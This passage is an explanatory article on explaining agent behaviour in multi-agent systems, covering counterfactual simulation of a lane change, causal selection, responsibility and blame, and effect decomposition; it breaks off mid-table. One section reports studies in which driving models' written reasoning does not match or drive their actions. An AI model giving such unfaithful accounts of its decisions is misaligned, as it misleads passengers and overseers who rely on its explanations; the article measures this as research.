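# Explainable AI for multi-agent systems: why interaction makes explanation harder and how explanations can be tested

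## What it means to explain an agent that acts among others

Explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for telling people why an AI system did what it did. Most of these methods were designed for systems that turn one input into one output, such as a program that labels a photograph. An agent instead acts, observes what follows, and acts again. *From Features to Actions* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish formally between explaining a single prediction and explaining a task that an agent carries out over many steps.

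In a multi-agent system, two or more agents act in one environment, and each agent's actions can change what the others see, do or gain. Examples include traffic, trading programs in a market, and teams of language-model agents that pass work to one another. Because the other agents help cause each agent's behaviour, an explanation of that behaviour has to take them into account.

### A lane change

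*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the basic elements of the problem with a simple traffic scene. A self-driving car is approaching a junction when another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn right. The self-driving car moves into the left lane. Its passenger did not expect this and asks why.

The car that the passenger asks about is the focal agent, which some papers call the ego agent. It has only a partial observation of the scene, because its sensors give the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their destinations. Its software therefore has to infer from the other car's slowing that it will probably turn. The focal agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. Here, an action is a setting of steering and acceleration. The joint action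 is the combination of all the agents' actions at one moment. A reward is a number that scores the result for one agent, and for a car it may combine travel time, smoothness and whether a collision was avoided.

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, set out how these parts fit together. In slightly simplified notation:

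- each agent draws its action from its own policy, π(action | own observations so far);
- the environment moves to a new state with probability T(new state | present state, joint action);
- each agent receives a reward R(present state, joint action, new state).

The joint action appears in the second and third lines, so the focal agent's action alone is not enough to predict where a lane change will lead or what it will gain. Both also depend on what the other drivers do at the same moment, and those drivers' next actions depend on what they see the focal agent do.

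### Three requests that sound alike

The passenger wants to know why one agent acted. That is the simplest request, and much of the research on explaining agents addresses it.

Suppose now that the lane change makes a third car brake, that the car behind it brakes harder, and that a minute later the left lane is at a standstill. A traffic controller who asks why there is a jam is asking for an explanation of a group outcome. Every driver had a good reason to brake, but even a complete list of those reasons would not explain the jam, because it came from the way each reaction set off the next. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of language-model agents that work in teams, describes the task as tracing which agent did what and how the agents' collaboration produced the result. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) states that existing methods can show why a component chose an action at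 a given step, but not why the whole run failed.

Suppose instead that two of the cars collide, and an investigator asks which agent is responsible. The cut-in, the lane change and the speed of a car in the left lane may all have been necessary for the crash, so the investigator needs a standard for what each driver should have done, as well as a list of causes. Assigning shares of an outcome, or responsibility for it, to agents or their actions is called attribution. Developers of language-model teams face the same question whenever a team returns a wrong answer. They read the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, actions and tool results in one run, to find where things went wrong. *XAgen* (2025) presents a tool for this that combines a visual log, automatic error identification and user feedback; its evaluation had eight participants.

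One well-known definition conflates the first and last of these requests. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) repeats it from a 2019 survey by the computer scientist Tim Miller, which describes an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility". Causal responsibility here means only having brought something about, so a lightning bolt can have it, and so can a driver who did everything right. Miller's survey also reports a more useful idea from the psychologist Denis Hilton, that an explanation is a conversation and has to answer what the other person asked. The passenger, the traffic controller and the investigator could all ask "why did that happen?" and each would need a different reply.

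### Counterfactuals, interventions and the choice of a cause

A counterfactual is a course of events that did not happen but would have happened if something had been different. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, made to see what happens. In the lane-change scene, a researcher could force the focal agent to stay in its lane or remove the other car.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a traffic light to distinguish three kinds of question. Someone who has only watched traffic can answer the first kind, such as whether cars tend to go when the light is green. The second kind is about interventions, such as what would change if the light turned red. The third kind is counterfactual and is about a drive that has already happened, such as whether a car that went through on green would still have gone if the light had been red. Counterfactual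 questions are the hardest because the answer must change one thing about the actual drive while keeping what else is known about it.

Their example also shows that much of a visible scene may not matter. Besides the green light, the scene contains a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked car. Chembu and colleagues count a road user or signal as active if its absence during the previous two seconds would have changed the moving car's speed, acceleration or heading. The green light is active by this test. The pedestrian is dormant, because they have no effect now but could have one by stepping into the road. The parked car is a distractor. A causal explanation of why the car is moving should leave out the pedestrian and the parked car, even though a description of the scene might include them.

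Because the alternatives never happened, a forward model has to generate them. A forward model is a simulator or a learned model that predicts how the scene and all its agents will continue from a given moment. Predicting all the agents is difficult because they react to one another. If the car that cut in is removed, the vehicles behind it will drive differently too, so a forward model that replayed their recorded movements would be inaccurate.

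Even a perfect forward model leaves too many causes to include in an explanation. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) point out that a crash at a junction depends on neither driver having been delayed earlier, and on somebody having invented the automobile, yet people immediately say that the driver who ran the red light caused it. Choosing the few causes worth naming is called causal selection. According to Quillien and Lucas, people imagine likely ways the situation could have gone that are close to what happened, then favour the factor most strongly correlated with the outcome across those imagined cases.

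In a game from their paper, a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. In the first box one ball in ten is green, in the second four in ten are blue, and all the others are black. The player wins only by drawing two coloured balls. Alice draws a green and a blue and wins. Both draws were necessary, so asking whether she would have won without one of them does not distinguish between them. But over many imagined rounds with the same odds, winning has a correlation of about 0.61 with drawing green and only 0.25 with drawing blue. The theory therefore singles out the green ball. Keeping the imagined rounds closer to Alice's real one changes both correlations, but the one for green remains higher.

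In the traffic scene, the free left lane corresponds to the blue ball. The car could not have changed lanes without it. But in most imagined versions of the scene, the lane is free whether or not the car uses it, while the car changes lanes only when there is a cut-in. The explanation given to the passenger should therefore cite the cut-in rather than the free lane.

Psychologists have not settled how people select which causes to mention in an explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* records that some scholars think causation can be explained without counterfactuals, and that others find that people's causal and counterfactual judgments can differ. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested people on both kinds of judgment at once and found that a new model, which also specifies the mental steps involved, performed only as well as the leading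 ones. An explanation method built on such a theory therefore assumes that the theory is a good approximation. Even a better theory of causal selection would describe only which causes people find worth mentioning, and two explanations of the same lane change can name different causes and both be true.

### Other agents, goals and the inside of the network

The same lane change can have two different true explanations. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes teleological from mechanistic explanations. A teleological explanation refers to a goal and has the form "x happened in order to bring about y". A mechanistic explanation refers to what came before and has the form "x happened because y happened". In multi-agent work, the mechanistic explanation is mainly about what other agents did. CEMA, the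 method Gyevnar and colleagues built to explain the lane change, produces both: the change shortens the time to the destination, and it does so because the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

Explaining why a car changed lanes requires both its purpose, to arrive sooner, and the event that prompted the change, another car cutting in. The purpose alone doesn't explain the timing, because the car had that purpose all along. The cut-in explains the timing, but not why the car changed lanes instead of braking. Counterfactuals can show either the cause or the purpose. "Had the other car not cut in, this car would have stayed in its lane" changes the cause. "Had this car stayed in its lane, it would have arrived later" changes the action, and so shows its purpose. When the agent is a machine, "purpose" means the destination or reward that the policy serves, not an inner wish.

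Explanations of internals concern how a trained network turns its inputs into an output. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of the input that most influence the next action. An engineer who suspects that the network ignores brake lights may want this kind of explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues call their own explanations "action explanations" to distinguish them from this work, and they say that other approaches may suit internals better. Their 2026 paper applies "mechanistic" to accounts of the network, while the 2024 work on the lane change applies it to the actions of other road users, so "explanation of internals" is a safer name for accounts of the network.

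### Why a list of weights does not answer the passenger

Many standard methods explain a decision by scoring how much each input contributed. In AIhub's *Interview with Bálint Gyevnár* (2024), the lead researcher on the lane-change work gives a hypothetical example in which the passenger hears that the car changed lanes because features X, Y and Z had importances of 5.2, −3.5 and 15.6. Explanations from these methods do take this form, and for a complicated system they would rank thousands of features.

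Even if the passenger knew that X, Y and Z were, say, the distance to the car ahead, its speed and the width of the lane, the answer would still fail. A cut-in is something another driver did at a particular moment, and the list splits it into several measurements without naming it. The weights also leave out what would have happened if the car had stayed where it was, which is most of what a surprised passenger wants to know, and they contain no goal. Gyevnar and colleagues write that there is no straightforward way to get a teleological explanation, one that refers to goals, from SHAP, a popular weighting method that researchers have repeatedly applied to driving.

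An experiment supports the complaint about goals. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. People were right 22.5% of the time with a saliency map, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation. The test was in a sense unfair to the saliency map, which was designed to explain the next action, but the same mismatch arises when a passenger asks about purpose and is given weights.

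Numerical weights can support a clear explanation. CEMA computes them for events that a passenger would recognise, such as another vehicle slowing down, and turns the highest-weighted of these into a sentence.

### Correct, useful and well liked

Researchers judge explanations by whether they are correct, how well they help people predict the agent, and how people rate them. Judging correctness requires ground truth, an independently known right answer. To test prediction, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* asking people to predict the agent's next action or overall goal. They argue that ratings alone are insufficient because they measure people's opinions of an explanation, not whether it served its purpose. They add that explanations have different purposes, so one that helps a researcher find a fault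 may not help a passenger decide when to trust a self-driving car.

These scores can move in opposite directions. When Gyevnár and colleagues let the language model Llama 3.3-70B query a driving simulator before explaining a scene, the preference score for its explanations fell from 2.81 to 2.36 out of 5, while accuracy in predicting the agent's next action from them rose from 27% to 64%. Another language model did the judging, so the figures provide little evidence about human preferences, but they show that one measure cannot replace the other. Human ratings have the same weakness. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the agent did not indicate whether they were right.

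The most important distinction is between a correct explanation and a persuasive one. A correct explanation identifies something that made a difference to what the agent did, which researchers can check by changing that factor and observing the agent. Listeners can report whether an explanation convinces them, but their reports cannot show whether it is true. For this reason, *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying heavily on human evaluation may shift attention towards persuasiveness.

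Some driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, but the path does not always match the reasoning. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took scenes in which the text committed to left or right and checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance, and a passenger could not have detected the mismatches from its fluent text alone.

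AutoVLA's good score is less reassuring than it looks because the content of its text had rather little effect on its actions, even though the two mostly agreed. On the same set of scenes, deleting the text moved the path by an average of 0.45 metres more than a harmless paraphrase did. Rewriting the stated decision moved it by 0.20 metres, and replacing the decision with a standard negation moved it by less than 0.02 metres. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) states that consistency between reasons and action is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, because the policy may reach its action by a route that bypasses the stated reasons. In the paper's example, a car changes lanes around a fallen tree. If the tree is the real reason, the car should go straight on once the tree is gone.

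A model that drives well does not necessarily answer causal questions well. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models and found no statistical correlation between accuracy on causal questions about a scene and accuracy in predicting the path a car should take when the scene changed.

There are six kinds of evidence on explanations in multi-agent systems. Formal analysis establishes what anyone could infer from given observations. Simulation experiments re-run a scene under changed conditions, and removal experiments take out or alter an agent to measure its contribution. Labelled failure records are traces in which someone has marked the agent and the step at fault. Studies with people measure what listeners understand and prefer. Events in deployed systems are the most realistic evidence but the hardest to use, because nobody can run them again.

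## Formal analysis: how interaction hides the causes of an action

Some of the difficulties that interaction creates follow from arithmetic or a proof, so better software will not remove them. The evidence for others is examples and plausible argument, and a new method might still overcome them.

### The number of joint actions

If each of n agents can choose among m actions, there are mⁿ possible joint actions. If twenty cars can each keep going, speed up, slow down, move left or move right, they have 5²⁰ possible joint actions in a single step, or about 95 trillion. Each additional car multiplies that number by five.

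The number of combinations certainly grows that fast, but this is less of a problem than it appears, because one action can be explained without examining every combination. Changing one car's action at a time gives only 80 alternatives to what happened, and changing two cars' actions together gives 3,040, all of which a simulator can run. The numbers become an obstacle when small changes reveal nothing. Some outcomes depend on six agents changing together, and there are about 159 million ways to change the actions of exactly six cars out of twenty.

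### Goals that other agents cannot see

In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber describe a simplified hiring system with an applicant and a recruiter. In each round, the recruiter chooses a preferred job (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender, and at the same time the applicant submits an application with her own job and gender. She gets an offer only if both match.

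Suppose a woman applies for an IT job and gets no offer. The recruiter may have wanted a woman for sales, in which case applying for sales would have succeeded, or for accounting, in which case it would have failed. The recruiter's preference is hidden, so the two cases look the same to her and she cannot know which application would have worked. She knows only that some application would have, which Finkbeiner and Siber call weak explainability.

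Showing her the recruiter's preference after the decision solves the problem, because she then knows why she failed in this round. It gives her no more control, since the recruiter may want something else in the next round.

The proof covers a small model, in which no explanation method could do better. The recruiter's choices in that model follow no pattern that would reveal the preference, but real observations often contain more information about goals, as the other car's slowing did in the lane-change scene.

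### Agents that adapt to one another

Suppose human drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way, and start cutting in front of it more often. A month later, the car brakes when a driver cuts in. The cut-in explains the braking, but the car's past braking helps explain why the driver cut in. Counterfactuals that predict the drivers' behaviour from recordings made in the first week will also be wrong, because the drivers have changed.

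Researchers more often argue than prove that learning makes agents' actions harder to explain, and formal work often leaves learning out. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) assume that every agent keeps the same policy throughout a run, so agents can react to one another but cannot learn new ways of reacting. A researcher could include learning by treating an agent's memory as part of the state of the environment, but this would make the model much larger.

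### When no single agent made the difference

Suppose two AI reviewers both approve faulty code, and one approval is enough to release it. If only one of them had rejected it, the other's approval would still have released it. By the usual counterfactual test, then, neither approval caused the release. Philosophers call this over-determination, meaning that more causes were present than the outcome needed.

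The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl treat such cases with structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations. Factors outside the model fix some of the variables, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from the other variables. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), explain the approach with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Both have perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. The equations are:

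- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws;
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock has not hit;
- the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, so the simple test does not count her throw as a cause. Halpern and Pearl instead let the analyst hold other variables at chosen values and ask whether the outcome then depends on the candidate. If the analyst holds Billy to not throwing, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause.

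On its own this rule would also make Billy's throw a cause, because the bottle depends on it if Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that, with the candidate at its actual value, the outcome still occurs under the chosen settings, even when the analyst returns any of the variables between the candidate and the outcome to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because his rock did not actually hit. If the analyst supposes that Suzy does not throw, lets Billy throw, and sets "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of no, the bottle stays whole. The full definition also requires that the cause and the outcome both happened and that the cause contains nothing superfluous.

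The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children count as causes. The same choice arises for a team of AI agents, where leaving the order of events out of the log can make an agent that did not affect the outcome count as a cause.

Chockler and Halpern extend the definition from a yes-or-no answer to a number. The degree of responsibility of a cause is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on that cause alone. Something that is not a cause has degree 0.

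If the winner of an election with eleven voters gets 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one voter's choice could decide the election. So k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 win the degree falls to 1/501. The same rule applies when voters control different numbers of votes. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter who controls eight votes has degree 1, and another voter has degree 1/2 because their choice becomes decisive once the first voter splits the eight votes 4–4.

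These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of the outcome. The six winning voters' degrees add up to 6, and those of the eleven unanimous voters to about 1.8. Dividing a fixed loss among agents requires a measure whose parts add up to the whole, such as the Shapley value. The degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016). It also depends on how the situation is modelled. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in the coarse model and 1 in the finer one, and it returns to 1/2 if the modeller excludes the case in which Billy, who has perfect aim, throws and misses.

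Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none of them knows which one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman who fired the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may use what the agent should have known instead of what it did know. For an AI agent with a partial view of a scene, the choice between these two standards can matter more than the causal analysis.

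Causes in this sense can also be hard to compute. Deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete even if every variable has only two values, so no known method is fast in all cases. Chockler and Halpern prove a related result for the degree of responsibility. These results describe the worst case, and in simpler cases such as a vote, counting is enough to find the causes.

### Causal graphs for one agent and for many

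The equations of a structural causal model define a graph, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Goldman and colleagues, 2022) builds such graphs for a single decision-maker. The models represent the computation that produces the agent's policy, so the possible causes of an action include features of the current state, rewards, the probabilities of what happens next, and the values of future states.

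In one scenario, a robot has to reach a goal before it breaks down. It turns left, away from a nearby goal worth 90 points. The analysis identifies three causes, scored using an adaptation of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility: the time left before failure (0.85), the robot's location (0.68) and the fact that it is not on a repair square (0.60). The explanation makes sense because the robot would have broken down on the direct route. In another scenario, the method shows that a reward for repairs has led the robot to seek repair repeatedly, which suggests that the reward was badly chosen.

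Even with one agent, the method must build a new graph for rewards and future values whenever the agent moves to a new state. If a task has no fixed end, the values of states can depend on each other in a loop, so Nashed and colleagues remove some arrows to get an approximate graph without loops. The worst-case running time of their exact general algorithm grows as two to the power of the number of variables. They also tested explanations of highway driving on 189 people, who preferred the causal explanations to those from older methods, but the method explained only the focal agent's decisions and treated the surrounding cars as part of its environment.

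If every agent has its own variable at every step, twenty agents over 100 steps need 2,000 action variables, besides those for the state of the environment. A computer can handle that many variables, but not the number of routes through the graph. In the model of Triantafyllou and colleagues, each state influences the next one directly and also through each agent's action. Twenty agents therefore create 21 routes from one state to the next, and 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, over ten steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues add that many routes have no clear meaning that would help a person understand the effect.

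A fixed graph has another drawback in traffic. Cars affect different cars as they move, so a graph drawn in advance must either link every pair or leave out some links that turn out to matter. This is a practical argument, not a theorem. CEMA avoids the fixed graph by re-running the scene in a simulator.

### Dividing one action's effect between agents and environment

Triantafyllou and colleagues ask how much of an action's effect passed through agents' later decisions and how much passed through the environment, instead of following individual routes.

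The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician accepts or overrides them. At step 10 the clinician accepts a recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the treatment eventually fails. The question is what would have happened if the clinician had instead chosen vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

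The method first infers from the record which chance events could have produced the actual run. It then changes the action, keeps those chance events, and works out what would have followed. Repeating this with many samples gives an 82% chance of success. Because the actual treatment failed, the total counterfactual effect is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

The next step is to imagine a mixed run in which the patient gets ventilation at step 10, as in reality, but the clinician and the AI afterwards act as they would have if the patient had received vasopressors.

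| Run | Treatment at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Mixed | Ventilation | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Alternative | Vasopressors | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 0.82 |

The actual and mixed runs differ only in the agents' later decisions, so 0.374 is the part of the effect that passes through the agents. The mixed and alternative runs differ only in the treatment at step 10 and its effects on the patient, so the remaining 0.446 passes through the environment. The parts are 45.6% and 54.4% of the total effect. They always sum to the total because the result of the mixed run is added in one part and subtracted in the other, so it cancels.

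Changing the treatment while holding all later decisions to what they actually were does not, in general, isolate the environment's part of the effect. Suppose a drug helps only if the doctors see an improvement and give further doses. Neither the first dose alone nor the later doses without it achieve anything, but together they save the patient. Measured separately, both parts are zero, although the total effect is 1. The formula gives this whole joint effect to the environment. A mirror-image formula, which begins by holding the later decisions fixed, would also add up to the total effect, but would give all of it to the agents. When agents and environment produce an effect together, its division between them therefore depends on the choice of formula.

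The method then uses the Shapley value to split the agents' part between the clinician and the AI, and the AI gets the larger share. For the environment's part, it measures how much knowing the patient's state at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. Nearly all the reduction comes from step 13, so an investigator would look there first. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such results to judge blame. A clinician who could foresee the effect on the patient but not the AI's later recommendations would receive 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10, instead of all of it.

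They tested the division of the effect between agents on 600 failed treatments, using 8,728 alternative actions that would each have made success at least 80 percentage points more likely. Adding the effect that passed through the clinician alone to the effect that passed through the AI alone gave totals that were wrong by up to 95%. The Shapley method always gave the right total. As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, the clinician's share shrank, reaching zero with complete trust. A sensible measure should behave this way, but that does not establish that the individual scores are correct.

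A second experiment shows how an effect can reach the outcome only through another agent's reactions. A language model, the planner, tells two actors in a grid which objects to collect and where to take them. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of the pink one it had been told to collect. The planner responded by sending that actor to a different delivery point. The other actor did not react and scored zero. The planner reacted but also scored zero, because its instructions change nothing in the grid until an actor carries them out. The actor that moved the object received all of the effect attributed to the agents.

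This follows from how the method defines an agent's effect, and it limits what a developer can learn from the scores. Many teams of language-model agents have a coordinator that only gives instructions. If its new instructions make a task fail, the method attributes the failure to the agents that followed them.

The 0.82 figure also depends on an assumption that no record can confirm. Suppose two drugs each save half of all patients, and a patient who took the first one died. The second drug would have failed too if the same people survive on either drug, but it would have worked if the drugs save opposite halves. The survival records would be identical in both cases. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume noise monotonicity, which means roughly that better luck never leads to a worse result, whatever the action. Under this assumption, the second drug would also have failed to save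 the patient. Some assumption of this kind is provably necessary, but whether this one holds for a given hospital or road is an empirical question, and they acknowledge that such assumptions are often violated in practice.

### Can explanations of the parts explain the whole?

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues that explaining the components cannot explain a failure of the whole, for three reasons. First, the explanations have no common scale, since one may highlight pixels and another may list tool calls. Second, errors carry over into later steps, so a misperception at one step may distort the reasoning two steps later and cause a visible failure only at the seventh step. Third, a system that serves many users at once produces thousands of overlapping explanations. The paper supports these reasons with argument and examples, but offers no proof or experiment.

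The claim is too strong if taken literally. In the formal models above, the agents' policies, the rules of the environment and the chance events together determine the whole run. Someone who had all of these could compute how an early error became a late failure, as the sepsis analysis does for a decision at step 10. Doing this requires a description of how each component would behave in situations that did not occur and of how the components connect, and a saliency map provides neither.

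True explanations of the parts, each made separately, need not add up to an explanation of the whole. The 11–0 election proves this weaker claim, because every voter can truthfully say that switching their own vote would have changed nothing, even though the eleven votes together decided the result. In the sepsis experiment, adding up the separate effects of the clinician and the AI left the same kind of gap.

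Handling many simultaneous users is mainly a record-keeping problem. If every message carries its request number, an investigator can separate the runs, except where they compete for the same resources. The paper also objects to SHAP, the weighting method, because a pipeline cannot meaningfully run without its perception module. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid that problem by keeping an agent's actions as recorded instead of removing the agent.

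### Explainability as a property that software can check

A designer can also check, before anything goes wrong, whether a system will give its participants enough information to explain what happens to them. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) expresses this requirement as a logical formula and presents software that checks whether a system meets it.

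One of their examples is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. The requirement for Bidder 1 is:

always [ lost → there is an X such that Bidder 1 knows that X caused the loss ]

Here X can be any of Bidder 1's own actions, such as failing to bid earlier. Bidder 1 "knows" a statement if it is true in every possible run that looks the same to Bidder 1 so far.

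Suppose Bidder 2 bids at the second step and Bidder 1 at the third. Bidder 1 lost because she did not bid at the first or second step. A bid at the second would have produced a tie, which the auctioneer would have settled at random. In a blind auction, Bidder 1 sees only the auctioneer's actions, her own bids and whether she has won. She cannot rule out that Bidder 2 bid at the first step, which would have made a bid at the second too late, so the blind auction fails the requirement. Publishing all bids satisfies it but reveals what the rivals did.

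A third design announces when the first bid is made but not who made it. Checks with the software confirmed that the announcement explains Bidder 1's loss in terms of its own timing and, with three to five bidders, keeps Bidder 2's bids private. With only two bidders, those bids are not private, because a bidder who has not yet bid knows that the other one did. The design also fails the stricter requirement that Bidder 1 know which of the other bidders' actions caused the loss. A system can provide one kind of explanation without providing another, so its designer has to decide which explanation each participant should get.

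Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that their algorithm always reaches an answer for the requirements they consider, provided the system has a finite number of states. It took less than a second on the auction with two bidders and about eight seconds with five. Checking time grows moderately with the size of the model, but the model grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their largest test, a coin-matching game with twelve players, had 4,096 transitions between states. The same game with twenty players would have more than a million, and if each player had five choices instead of two, it would have 95 trillion, as in the traffic example.

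## Re-running a driving scene to find the causes of one action

CEMA, the method Gyevnar and colleagues built to explain the lane change, doesn't need a predefined causal graph. It rewinds the scene to a moment before the lane change, simulates it forward many times, and identifies what tends to occur with the lane change across those runs. The reason to expect this pattern to reveal a good cause comes from psychology.

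### The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien and Lucas call their theory of causal selection the counterfactual effect size model. In Alice's ball game, it favoured the green ball because winning correlated most strongly with green across imagined rounds. The model also specifies how people imagine those rounds. For each uncertain factor, such as the colour of a ball, the chance that an imagined round contains the value x is

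s × (1 if x actually happened, otherwise 0) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

Here Pr(x) is the ordinary probability of x, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how closely people's imagined rounds follow the actual one. At s = 0, people would imagine rounds without regard to Alice's, and at s = 1 they would imagine only her actual round, so nothing would vary. A value of 0.73 fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments best. At that value, the green ball turns up in about 76% of imagined rounds and the blue ball in about 84%. Winning then has a correlation of about 0.75 with green and 0.58 with blue, a smaller gap than at s = 0.

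In one experiment, a player drew one ball from each of three urns, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls were coloured, and needed two coloured balls to win. When all three balls were coloured, participants gave the most credit to the draw from the 50% urn (6.5 on a nine-point scale, against 5.5 for the 5% urn and 5.1 for the 95% urn). Other participants, who saw a player miss at the 95% urn and win with the other two, gave more credit to the 5% urn than to the 50% urn (7.7 against 6.4). The rules and odds were the same both times, so the reversal must come from what happened in each round. The model predicts this reversal, but a version with s = 0 does not.

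In a game with a different winning rule, a rival theory fit the average ratings better than the model did. The rival theory combines how necessary and how sufficient a cause was. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.98, against 0.80 for the model, but there were only five averages to compare.

Quillien and Lucas mention that their formula can be derived by supposing that people rewind the world to an earlier moment and play it forward again, with each factor having a small chance at every instant of leaving its actual course. CEMA does much the same with traffic. How far its simulated runs stray from the real one depends on how far back it rewinds and on the probabilities in its forward model, rather than on a parameter s.

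### Rewinding and simulating

The procedure has five steps:

1. Rewind the recorded scene to a moment before the queried action began.
2. Use the forward model to simulate K continuations.
3. For each continuation, record whether the queried action happens again (y = 1) or not (y = 0), and what rewards the focal agent earns.
4. To find mechanistic causes, describe how the other agents behave in each run, and train a classifier to predict y from these descriptions. The descriptions with the largest weights are the leading causes.
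5. To find teleological causes, take the average of each reward over the runs with y = 1 and subtract its average over the runs with y = 0. The rewards with the largest differences are the leading purposes.

The forward model in the driving tests is IGP2, the planner that also drives the focal car. IGP2 uses each other vehicle's movements so far to estimate how likely that vehicle is to be heading for each possible destination, and by which path. Each simulated run uses these estimates to draw one destination and path for each of the other vehicles. A search procedure then tries sequences of manoeuvres for the focal car and picks one that scores well. Because the draws differ, the focal car changes lanes in some runs and stays in its lane in others.

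The method depends on this variation. If the car changed lanes in all K runs, there would be nothing to compare. IGP2 gives some possible paths almost no probability, so Gyevnar and colleagues raise the small probabilities a little before sampling. If a vehicle has d possible paths and path i has probability θᵢ, they replace θᵢ with

(θᵢ + α) / (1 + dα)

and set α to 0.1. Three paths with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would then have probabilities of about 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08.

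CEMA rewinds to a different moment for each kind of cause. To find the purposes of the lane change, it goes back to just before the change, because the rewards depend only on what the car does from then on. To find how other vehicles' behaviour influenced it, CEMA goes back further, to the start of whatever the focal car was doing before the lane change. If the simulations began after the cut-in, every run would contain it, so CEMA could not measure whether the cut-in correlates with the lane change.

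Gyevnar and colleagues limit the search to the five seconds before the question, to save time and to avoid irrelevant causes. An explanation therefore cannot include a driver's behaviour ten seconds before the question, even if that behaviour started the sequence.

### Describing the other vehicles, one slice at a time

A simulated run is a long list of positions and speeds, which would make a poor explanation. CEMA turns it into yes-or-no descriptions of each vehicle. Some record whether the vehicle is speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed, whether it is faster than the focal car, slower or about the same, and whether it stops. Others record its longest manoeuvre, such as following a lane or giving way, and its longest higher-level action, such as changing lanes or leaving the road at an exit.

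Most of these descriptions use averages over time, which can hide a cause. Suppose the other car drives 3 metres per second faster than the focal car for four seconds while it overtakes and cuts in, and then 3 metres per second slower for four seconds. Its average speed over the eight seconds equals the focal car's, so CEMA would describe it as "same speed" and omit both the overtaking and the slowing. More generally, the behaviour described may make the lane change more likely at one time and less likely at another, and the two effects can cancel out.

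CEMA therefore splits each run at the moment the queried action began in the real scene and describes the two slices separately. In the example, the other car is "faster" in the earlier slice and "slower" in the later one. The method can use more slices, but Gyevnar and colleagues used only these two in the driving tests.

Each slice gets its own logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives every description a weight, adds up the weights of the descriptions that apply to a run, and converts the total into a probability that the focal car changes lanes. A large positive weight means the lane change becomes much more likely when the description applies. Every description is either true or false, so differences of scale do not distort the weights.

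### The lane change worked through

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe ten simulated runs that begin before the cut-in.

| Run | Earlier slice: other car cuts in | Later slice: other car slows | Later slice: oncoming car speeds up | Focal car changes lanes | Time to destination (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 20 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 21 |
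| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 20 |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | 19 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no | 29 |
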